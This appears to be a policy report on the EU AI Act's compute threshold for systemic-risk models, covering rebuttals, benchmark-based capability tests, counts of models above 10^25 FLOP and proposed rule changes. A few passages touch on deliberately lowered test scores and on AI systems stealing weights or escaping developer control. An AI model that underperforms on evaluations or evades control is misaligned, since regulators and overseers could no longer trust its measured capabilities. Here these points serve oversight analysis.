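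The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms, uses the same phrase for companies that contest their classification as "gatekeepers". In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were exceptions, although they had passed the size thresholds. It rejected the arguments of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. The standard is demanding but can be met. Those cases were decided on market position, so they offer little guidance on test scores.

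The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Capability tends to rise with compute, so a model at 10^26 is more likely to be among the most advanced than one at 1.1 × 10^25, and its provider needs a stronger case. Compute just above the threshold is weak evidence that a model is among the most advanced. The more models there are above the threshold, the weaker that evidence becomes. In 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold already. He added that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it.

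A provider whose model far exceeds the compute threshold may still rebut the presumption if it can show how it used the compute. It should break the total down by training stage, which it needs to do anyway to support its compute estimate.

### The decision and what follows

Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the provider can respond to a draft decision and see the Commission's file, except for confidential material and other companies' business secrets. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision.

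The lack of a deadline matters because the systemic-risk duties continue while a rebuttal is pending. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. For example, if a model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 May and the Commission accepts the rebuttal on 1 October, the provider has had five months of duties that the model did not warrant, and the acceptance does not cancel them retroactively. If the model is genuinely open-source, its provider regains the exemptions from some of the ordinary duties once the rebuttal is accepted.

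Rebuttal is therefore most useful to a provider that expects to maintain a model for years. A provider that plans to replace its model within a few months may finish most of the compliance work before it receives an answer.

After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the model changes substantially or if the provider learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then turn the acceptance into a rejection. A major upgrade built on the same pre-training run could reopen the question, even if the provider sells it under a new name.

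The Commission can also designate the model later. *Recital 111* of the Act lists criteria including the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Several of these have little to do with benchmark scores, so even if a provider rebutted the presumption because its model reasoned poorly, the model could still be a candidate for designation once millions of people used it.

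How a provider can leave the tier later depends on how its model entered it.

| How the model entered the tier | When the duties begin | Right to ask for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| The presumption applied, and the provider did not contest it or lost | When the model meets the legal condition | None in Article 52, though the Commission may set conditions for reassessment in its decision |
| The Commission designated it because the provider had failed to notify | When the model met the condition, so the duties are backdated | None in Article 52 |
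| The Commission designated it on the Annex XIII criteria | When the Commission informs the provider | After six months, with objective, detailed and new reasons, and again six months after each refusal |

A model that deserved its classification in 2025 may be far behind the leaders by 2027. If the Commission designated the model on the Annex XIII criteria, its provider can ask for reassessment every six months. A provider that notified on time and whose rebuttal the Commission rejected has no equivalent right. The Commission partly fills this gap by saying that its decisions may take account of uncertainty and outline conditions for a future reassessment. A provider that expects to be rejected should therefore ask the Commission to include such conditions in its decision, for example a review once the model's scores fall a stated distance behind those of the leaders.

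### What the Commission has published and asked for

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or any decision on a rebuttal, although it has been able to take such decisions since 2 August 2025. It is also not public whether any provider has filed a rebuttal.

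Without the list, a company that wants to adapt another company's model has to ask the supplier whether the model is classified as having systemic risk, because the classification can affect the adapting company's duties. Even with a complete list, outsiders would not know why a model was missing. Its compute might be below the threshold, the definition might not cover it, the Commission might have accepted a rebuttal, or the provider might never have notified the Commission.

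Some disputes may never produce a formal decision. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient. A provider told in a dialogue that its argument is weak may drop it.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026, indicate what it expects from providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the office assumes they have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about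 their additional duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer.

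A provider needs answers to the same questions while its rebuttal is pending, because its duties continue. If asked who can copy the model's weights, it cannot reply that it expects an exemption. The requests also make it riskier for a company not to check whether its model passes 10^25 FLOP, since it may have to explain why it didn't.

### Measuring high-impact capabilities

Under Article 51, the Commission should evaluate high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Its 2025 guidelines left the choice of tools to later legislation. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) offers one candidate tool. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

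The method starts with a basket of existing benchmarks. The proposed basket contains MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and subsets of SWE-Bench-verified (fixing real software faults) and MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering).

An evaluator then collects the scores of many models and applies principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so a few combinations capture most of the differences. In research that Hobbhahn and colleagues cite, three combinations accounted for 97% of the variation. Their own example uses the first four benchmarks and more than 30 models.

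The evaluator uses the weights to combine each model's results into one score, then compares it with the score of a reference model. A model that reaches the reference score counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference for illustration and leave the real choice to the authorities. To save effort, they propose testing in tiers, so that evaluators can skip the remaining tests if a model does badly on individual benchmarks.

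This method can detect the effect of training data quality on capability, which a FLOP count does not reflect. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that this effect can be large, and a provider claiming that its model is weak for its compute is usually relying on it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method's results depend on which models and benchmarks the evaluator includes, and that it is not fully clear what the combined score represents. They do not address whether the method is suitable for the legal classification. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months, and they list measures against providers that deliberately lower their models' scores. Scores can also be misleadingly high if the training data contained the test questions, a problem that the private benchmarks they suggest would reduce. All six benchmarks require answers in text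 or code, so the method cannot usefully assess a video generator.

### A language model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A hypothetical company plans a dense language model with 100 billion parameters and trains it on 20 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company's data are poorly filtered and its methods are out of date, and the finished model performs like models trained with a tenth of the compute.

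The company has to notify the Commission before it can test the finished model, so it forecasts the model's score. It trains three small versions with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, which score 36%, 44% and 52% on GPQA-diamond. Each tenfold increase in compute adds eight points. The full run uses twelve times as much compute as the largest of these, so the forecast is 52 + 8 × log10(12), or about 61%. The three small runs together use less than a tenth as much compute as the full one.

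The forecast is the weakest part of the first submission. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting a model's capabilities from scaling laws as "still elusive", and reinforcement learning after the main training run could raise the score well above the trend. The company should forecast a range of scores, list all the further training it plans, and send actual results as soon as it has them.

Suppose the finished model scores 60% on that benchmark. The next table shows a simplified version of the Joint Research Centre method, with invented weights and scores.

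| Benchmark | Weight | The company's model | Older reference model | Recent reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.25 | 70 | 72 | 90 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.30 | 60 | 54 | 92 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.30 | 75 | 60 | 98 |
| HumanEval | 0.15 | 92 | 90 | 98 |
| Weighted total | | 71.8 | 65.7 | 94.2 |

The company's model has high-impact capabilities when compared with the older reference, but it scores more than 20 points below the recent one. The recent reference fits the law better, so GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would be the wrong comparison in late 2026. The company should also add newer and harder tests, because its model scores close to the leaders on easy ones such as HumanEval.

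The provider has to compare its model with the most advanced models, whatever their size. Showing that it performs like much smaller models is not enough by itself, because a small model can be among the most advanced. Regnier said DeepSeek, for example, had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

The Commission may suspect that the company has understated its model's abilities in the tests. The company can best answer this by letting outside evaluators run the tests, with the tools and prompts that get the most out of the model, and by submitting the full results instead of selected averages. It should also test separately for the dangerous abilities on the Code's list, because a mediocre average could hide an unusual ability to find software flaws, especially if the company trained the model heavily on code.

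The compute figure helps this company. The estimate is only 20% above the threshold, and with an error of 30% either way the true total could be between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25, so it may be below the threshold. The estimate is also less than a third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. If the finished model's results match the forecast, the Commission should accept the rebuttal, probably with conditions about further training. If the company later adds a large amount of reinforcement learning, it will have to notify the Commission again.

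### A text-to-video model at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A second hypothetical company has trained a video generator with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The generator turns written descriptions into 20-second clips with sound and matches the best on the market in quality. The company should state that its compute estimate includes attention.

The provider's main argument is that the model is far less capable overall than the most advanced models. The file should include the model's scores on visual-reasoning tests and show that it cannot write usable code or carry out a multi-step task. It should also report whether the complete service, including its prompt rewriter, can display dangerous written instructions.

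The company can also argue that even if realistic video counts as a high-impact capability, a model that produces only video cannot carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. This is a characteristic of the model and would remain true with every filter removed. Watermarks and a ban on depicting politicians are mitigations, so they would not help the company rebut the presumption and belong in its risk assessment instead.

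The provider's case is weakest on manipulation, and only a direct test can address that. Suppose viewers make 5,000 judgements about clips from the new model and 5,000 about clips from an older generator trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. They mistake the new model's clips for real footage 46% of the time and the older generator's 44%. The margin of error on the two-point difference is about two points, or more if each viewer judged many clips, so the true gap is probably small. This would support the claim that the model adds little to what people can already do.

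A market leader might well get a worse result, such as 60% against 44%. The company would have to include that result too, because the Commission can reverse an acceptance based on misleading information. The company could also weaken its case by advertising the model as the most realistic on the market while its lawyers argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

The compute figure counts against this company because the total is still about 1.6 × 10^25 even if its estimate is 30% too high. The company's breakdown by training stage should show how much of that compute was used to keep long, sharp clips consistent.

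The company's main argument depends on whether a video model has to match the best models of all kinds or only the best video models, which remains unsettled. This uncertainty makes it hard to call the presumption into question "manifestly", so the Commission would probably reject the rebuttal unless the viewer test clearly favoured the company. A generator with the same compute but only average quality would have a much better chance, because it would be behind the leaders on either reading.

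The Commission could still designate the leading model as having systemic risk after accepting the company's rebuttal. The company should therefore prepare to release the model under the full systemic-risk duties, starting with the assessment of manipulation, the one risk it cannot dismiss in its rebuttal.

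## How often thresholds catch low-risk models

The European Commission has not published its list of models with systemic risk, so estimates of how often the 10^25 FLOP threshold catches low-risk models have to start from outside counts. Epoch AI made a detailed count in mid-2025, naming 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Anywhere from none to nearly all of these models are low-risk, depending on how the term is defined.

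### The 33 models

Thirty of the 33 models are language models, many of which also accept images. The other three, or 9%, are the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which Epoch AI included mainly because they outperformed Meta's Movie Gen. Epoch AI found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale. The 33 models come from 12 developers, within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the experts behind the Code of Practice expected.

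The newest models on the list came out in May 2025, and it doesn't include Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July. The wider database has grown since then. *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's page on the database's coverage, gives a total of 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, but that figure includes models of every size, so the mid-2025 list remains the latest breakdown by type above 10^25.

Epoch AI rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten, including all three video generators, as speculative. Even the compute figures that Epoch AI labels "confident" could be wrong by a factor of three. Six of the language models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so an error of 30% could put any of them below the threshold. The American start-up Inflection AI said that one of the six, Inflection-2.5, had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 ×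 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because the model beat its predecessor, Inflection-2, on a range of tests.

Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it. For some, the margin of error extends above the threshold. For others, the developer disclosed too little for an estimate, but the model's leaderboard position and the developer's resources made a large training run plausible.

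### What the search could not find

Epoch AI examined recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find models from lesser-known developers, it searched language benchmarks and leaderboards for models that scored at least as high as the weakest of three early models above 10^25 FLOP. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

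Searching by benchmark score is a poor way to find models that are weak for their compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on badly filtered data might have had mediocre results and not stood out on any leaderboard, although it would have one of the best claims to be a low-risk exception. Epoch AI also estimated compute from benchmark results for models such as GPT-4o, whose developers had disclosed little. A weak model assessed this way would get a low estimate and drop off the list, so the list probably undercounts weak language models.

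The list also misses specialised models, because recommenders and driving models do not appear on chatbot leaderboards. Meta's advertising model GEM, which could plausibly have passed 10^25, is not on it. Epoch AI says its database probably covers specialised fields such as audio generation less well. Rahman and colleagues noted that companies selling cybersecurity software often keep technical details private, and that laboratories may train large models without announcing them.

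If the search missed a total of ten recommenders and driving models above 10^25, non-language models would make up 13 of 43, or 30%. A rule based only on compute would catch all of them, but the legal definitions in the EU, California and New York already exclude purpose-built recommenders and driving models, so the share of low-risk models among those the laws cover would hardly change. Counting internal models that the search missed could lower that share, since a laboratory's unreleased models are often its most capable.

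### The rate under three definitions

**Only non-language models are low-risk.** This definition assumes that every video generator is harmless enough to exempt and that no language model is. Under it, 3 of the 33 models above the threshold are low-risk, or 9%. The compute estimates for all three are speculative, and if all three models are actually below the threshold, the rate is zero. If the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance, which are among the 22 uncertain models, are above the threshold and the other 20 are not, the rate is 5 of 35, or 14%.

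The assumption about video generators is weakest for manipulation. According to an entry dated 3 December 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, American adults correctly identified AI-generated images about 71% of the time for early Midjourney models, but only 54% of the time, close to guessing, for models released since 2025. AI-generated video may also be getting harder to identify. However, the mid-2025 search found no image generator above 10^25, which supports the providers' argument that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

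**Language models far behind the frontier are low-risk too.** Inflection-2 took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, took about 5 × 10^26, fifty times as much. If a language model has to be at least that far behind to count as low-risk, the two Inflection models count alongside the three video generators, and the rate is 15%. If it only has to have used less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, 19 language models count alongside the video generators, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and the rate is 67%. Eight models on the list have no compute figure: the three video generators and five language models, such as OpenAI's o3. Both rates assume that those five language models are not far behind.

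**Models whose developers' own tests show no dangerous capability are low-risk.** Epoch AI did not record safety tests, so the share of low-risk models depends on how an analyst treats missing results. OpenAI did not rate any model "High" for cybersecurity until GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so all seven of its language models on the list were below that level. Counting those seven and the three video generators, 10 of the 33 models (30%) are low-risk if only cyberattacks are considered.

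If other developers' models of the same age were no more dangerous, nearly every model on the list would count as a low-risk exception. At least one, Claude Opus 4, would not. Anthropic released it with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Leaving it out gives 32 of 33, or 97%. But reaching that figure requires counting a missing test as a pass and a rating below "High" as proof of harmlessness. An analyst who required published tests on all four of the Code's risks might accept almost none of the models, because a cybersecurity rating is no evidence about manipulation.

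| Models counted as low-risk | Number of 33 | Over-inclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Video generators | 3 | 9% |
| Also language models with a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute or less | 5 | 15% |
| Also language models with less than a thirtieth | 11 | 33% |
| Also language models with less than a tenth | 22 | 67% |
| Video generators and OpenAI models below "High" for cybersecurity | 10 | 30% |
| Everything except Claude Opus 4 | 32 | 97% |

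The 22 uncertain models could raise the higher figures. If all of them were above 10^25 but below a tenth of Grok 4's compute, the 67% would rise to 80% (44 of 55).

The same exercise gives a very different result at the American threshold of 10^26. Only two models on the list are estimated to exceed it, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 would be a third. None of the three is narrow, and none used less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute.

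### How far behind is far enough?

Most of the range from 9% to 67% comes from where the cut-off for lagging models is set, and compute is a poor basis for setting it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model to date. Epoch AI scores Grok 4 at 147.4 and GPT-5 at 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

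The ranking can also be wrong in the other direction. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it is just above the one-tenth cut-off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released more than a year later, took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and falls below the cut-off, although it was a much better model.

Test scores would give a cleaner comparison, but they make almost every old model look weak. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models on the list, scored 146.8 after its release in April 2025. At 14 points a year, the best models of December 2026 would score more than 20 points higher than o3, many times the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5. All 30 language models are therefore far behind today's leaders.

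It may still have been right for the threshold to cover these models. GPT-4 was the most advanced model in the world when OpenAI released it in March 2023, so a rule that covered it then would have been working properly. Ageing causes over-inclusion only later, when a model has fallen behind but its provider still has the top tier's duties. Much of that burden does not yet apply to the models on this list, because Article 111 of the AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Some providers will have withdrawn their old models by then.

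A fairer test of the threshold is how far behind the models were when they were released. Of the 25 models with compute figures, only two had used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run at the time: Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released after Grok-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best coding models of its day, so at most one of the 25, Pangu Ultra, was plausibly weak from the start. By this measure, the three video generators accounted for more of the threshold's over-inclusion in mid-2025 than lagging language models did.

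### Forecasts of the number of models

The number of models above both thresholds will probably grow quickly. The main forecasts date from spring 2025.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
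| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give ranges that they expect to contain the true figure with 90% probability. The ranges in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) come from two scenarios: a conservative one, in which spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion because progress disappoints, and an aggressive one, in which that spending reaches about $1 trillion by 2030.

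To make its forecast, Epoch AI first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from expected spending, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumed that other developers' runs would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, and counted how many would pass each threshold. Using the pattern from one unusual year instead of another can change the count by up to a factor of two.

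Epoch AI expects about 80 models above 10^26 by the start of 2028, about a year earlier than Kumar and Manning do. Epoch AI's first forecast, of 30 models, is for a date only weeks away, but the mid-2025 list is too old to check it. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold of 10^25 within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

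Both of Epoch AI's counts leave out many models that the law may treat separately. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Under the EU's one-third rule, similar training by another company could create a new model, as Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 may have done.

The forecast also covers only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users. When Epoch AI made the forecast, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Models far behind the frontier are the least likely to count as notable, so the forecast undercounts lagging models more than leading ones.

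### Why lagging models should become the main source

A fixed threshold catches more models that are well behind the frontier as the frontier moves away from it. Before Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, no known training run had reached 10^26 FLOP, so every known model above 10^25 had used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model that matches the largest run at release will have used only a tenth as much compute as the largest run about 17 months later. Chips are also getting cheaper, so more companies can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP without coming near the frontier.

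The number of models close to the frontier grows much more slowly. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If their central forecast is right and the mid-2025 list is a fair starting point, developers will release about 132 more models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Over those three and a half years, 49 to 56 of them would be near the frontier on release. The other 76 to 83, or about 60%, would have used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run at the time.

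Narrow models would have to become much more common to match that. Their share has been small at both scales where anyone has counted. The first two models above 10^23 FLOP were the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, but Rahman and colleagues found no later game-playing model at that scale. In their 2024 count, seven models, or 9%, did not use language. Video generators make up the same share of the 10^25 list. If 9% of the 165 models expected by the end of 2028 are non-language models, there will be about 15 of them.

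| Forecast for the end of 2028 | All models above 10^25 | Far behind in compute on release, since mid-2025 | Non-language, at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 103 | 14–21 | 9 |
| Central | 165 | 76–83 | 15 |
| High end | 306 | 217–224 | 28 |

Lagging models outnumber narrow ones in all three cases, but at the low end a few more video or robotics models could reverse that. The 9% may be too low, because image, video and robotics models were more common among the models whose compute Rahman and colleagues could not confirm. However, some of the models in that 9% would fall outside the legal definitions, and excluding them would lower the figure.

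The same would happen to the American threshold a few years later. Epoch AI expects 11 notable models in 2030 to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Even if there had been that many in each of the five preceding years, they would account for only 55 of the 235 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030. About three quarters would have been more than a factor of ten behind the largest run when they were released, and their developers could not rebut the models' status under California's or New York's law.

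### Whether lagging models are really low-risk

These calculations show which models will be far behind in compute, but some of those models will still be capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a thirteenth of Grok-3's compute and came out in the same month. If a fifth of the 76 to 83 lagging models in the central forecast were similarly efficient, about 60 to 66 would remain as candidates for over-inclusion, roughly four times the number of narrow models. The two groups would be equal only if about four fifths of the lagging models were strong despite their low compute, which is unlikely. Still, better training methods spread quickly between companies, so an analyst should not assume that a model is weak because it used a tenth or a thirtieth of the leader's compute.

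A model can also trail the leaders and still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best model with downloadable weights for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A lag of half a year therefore gives little reassurance, particularly when anyone can remove a model's safeguards.

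The EU's standard, which moves with the frontier, would therefore count more lagging models as wrongly caught than California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. Those definitions stay fixed, and a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2028, even if newer models have surpassed it.

Lagging models will produce more disputes than video generators or other narrow models. If the central forecast holds and providers contest the status of every model that was far behind on release, the Commission will receive about two rebuttals a month until the end of 2028.

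## What changes to the rules would reduce over-inclusion

Rule-makers can reduce over-inclusion by changing the number in a compute threshold, adding a second test, or basing the duties on something other than a model's training compute. A change that exempts language models far less capable than the leading ones may still leave video generators covered, so the choice depends partly on which kind of over-inclusion matters most.

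| Change to the rule | Low-risk models it would free | Risky models it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fixed threshold | Weak or ageing models just above the old number | Efficient models that match larger ones |
| Threshold that moves with the frontier | Ageing models, if the regulator reapplies it to them | Models that trail the leaders but are still dangerous |
| Capability test after the compute count | Models that are weak for their compute, however large | Models with understated scores or one dangerous skill |
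| Exclusion by modality | Video generators | Generators of convincing deepfakes, and some biological models |
| Revenue condition | Low-risk models from small companies | Dangerous models from small companies |
| Duties on companies instead of models | Models from companies that do little frontier work | Dangerous models from newcomers |
| Designation below the threshold | None directly, but it makes a higher threshold safer | Models the regulator does not know about |

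### The European debate

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 of the AI Act already lets providers contest a classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

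The Commission can raise the compute threshold or add a capability benchmark without a new law. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the same power covers additional benchmarks and indicators. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Moving the duties from models to companies, however, would take a new law.

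In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The EU amended the Act in July, but in September Ansari listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold by early December.

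Because California and New York offer no rebuttal, only a change in the law can exempt a low-risk foundation model above 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's threshold is also set by statute. Both states partly make up for this with a higher threshold and lighter duties for smaller companies.

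### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues give the Commission the most specific advice. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their study for the Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's position.

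The table shows how this change would have affected the 25 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that have a compute estimate. It groups them by a rough judgement of their quality and compares three higher thresholds. The middle threshold, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is a tenth of the compute used to train Grok-3, the largest training run on the list.

| Position in mid-2025 | Models | Covered at 3 × 10^25 | Covered at 4.6 × 10^25 | Covered at 10^26 |
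|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still strong | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Still in training | Llama 4 Behemoth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At or near the front on release, then overtaken | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Behind the leaders from the start | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2, GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra, Aramco Metabrain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
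| Total | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 |

A threshold of 10^26 would have freed 23 models from the rules. Nineteen of them were lagging by mid-2025, though some in the bottom group, such as Mistral Large 2, were good models. It would have freed the list's two European models, both from Mistral, as France presumably hoped. But it would also have freed Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which were still strong.

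One of the two models left above 10^26, Claude Opus 4, may be below it. Epoch AI calls its figure for the model speculative and thinks the true total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 might have missed the one model on the list that Anthropic released with stricter protections against biological weapons. The eight models without a figure include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models at the time. If all eight were also below 10^26, the threshold would have covered models from only one or two companies.

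On the same figures, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have worked better. It would still have covered all five strong models and excluded 14 others, nine of them from the group that never led. It would have covered 11 models in total, within the range of 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend. However, this judgement is made in hindsight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute is only 13% above that threshold, well within the margin of error that the Commission accepts.

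Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. In Kumar and Manning's central forecast, developers will release about 17 models above 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The higher threshold would therefore catch roughly the intended number of new models in 2026 but too many by 2028.

### Moving the threshold with the frontier

A regulator could instead set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would reset every three months and cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest model at the start of the period. Their central forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A factor of about three would lower the central forecast to 6 to 8 models, and a factor of about 30 would raise it to 20 to 24.

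The regulator also has to decide whether a model keeps the status it had at release. If it does, the rule reduces the number of new models with extra duties but not the number of old ones. If the regulator reapplies the threshold as the frontier moves, ageing models lose their extra duties automatically. Such a rule would have covered GPT-4 at its release and stopped covering it when Grok-3 appeared.

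If the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest training run, one company's run could move it a long way. Before Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, half the EU's present figure. Grok-3 would have raised it about ninefold, to roughly 4.5 × 10^25. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could not have known a few months ahead whether the duties would apply.

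Erben and colleagues raise this problem of uncertainty and add that leading laboratories might time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. Basing the threshold on the trend across several frontier models would make it steadier. They prefer continuous assessment by a dedicated expert body, with formal reviews twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved, and how much the compute needed has fallen because of better methods. They want the regulator to publish the range it expects for future thresholds, because a large training run takes two to six months and companies need to plan.

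A moving threshold suits the EU's law better than the American ones, because the EU's definition of systemic risk moves with the frontier while the American definitions of catastrophic risk stay fixed. Better methods also let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, since that would bring many old models back under the rules.

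### Adding a capability test

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone and suggest it may work best as an inexpensive first filter. In the EU, the rebuttal procedure already provides a second check, but the provider has to ask for it and carry out the systemic-risk duties while it waits. If the second check were automatic, every provider with a model above the compute threshold would submit its scores on specified tests, and the heaviest duties would begin only if the model scored close enough to the leading models.

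A capability test can exempt a model that is weak despite a very large training run. Suppose the cut-off were 14 points below the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is about one year of progress. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, five times the American threshold of 10^26, but by late 2026 it was probably about 20 points behind the best models, so the test would exempt it.

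The drawback is that a developer can estimate compute before training but has scores only afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues note that a regulator can hardly require precautions during training if the developer learns later that the rule applies. Developers would therefore have to start protecting the weights at the compute threshold, and only the full risk assessment could wait for the scores. One advantage of tests over compute records is that outsiders can repeat them, and they would need to, because a developer would benefit from a low score.

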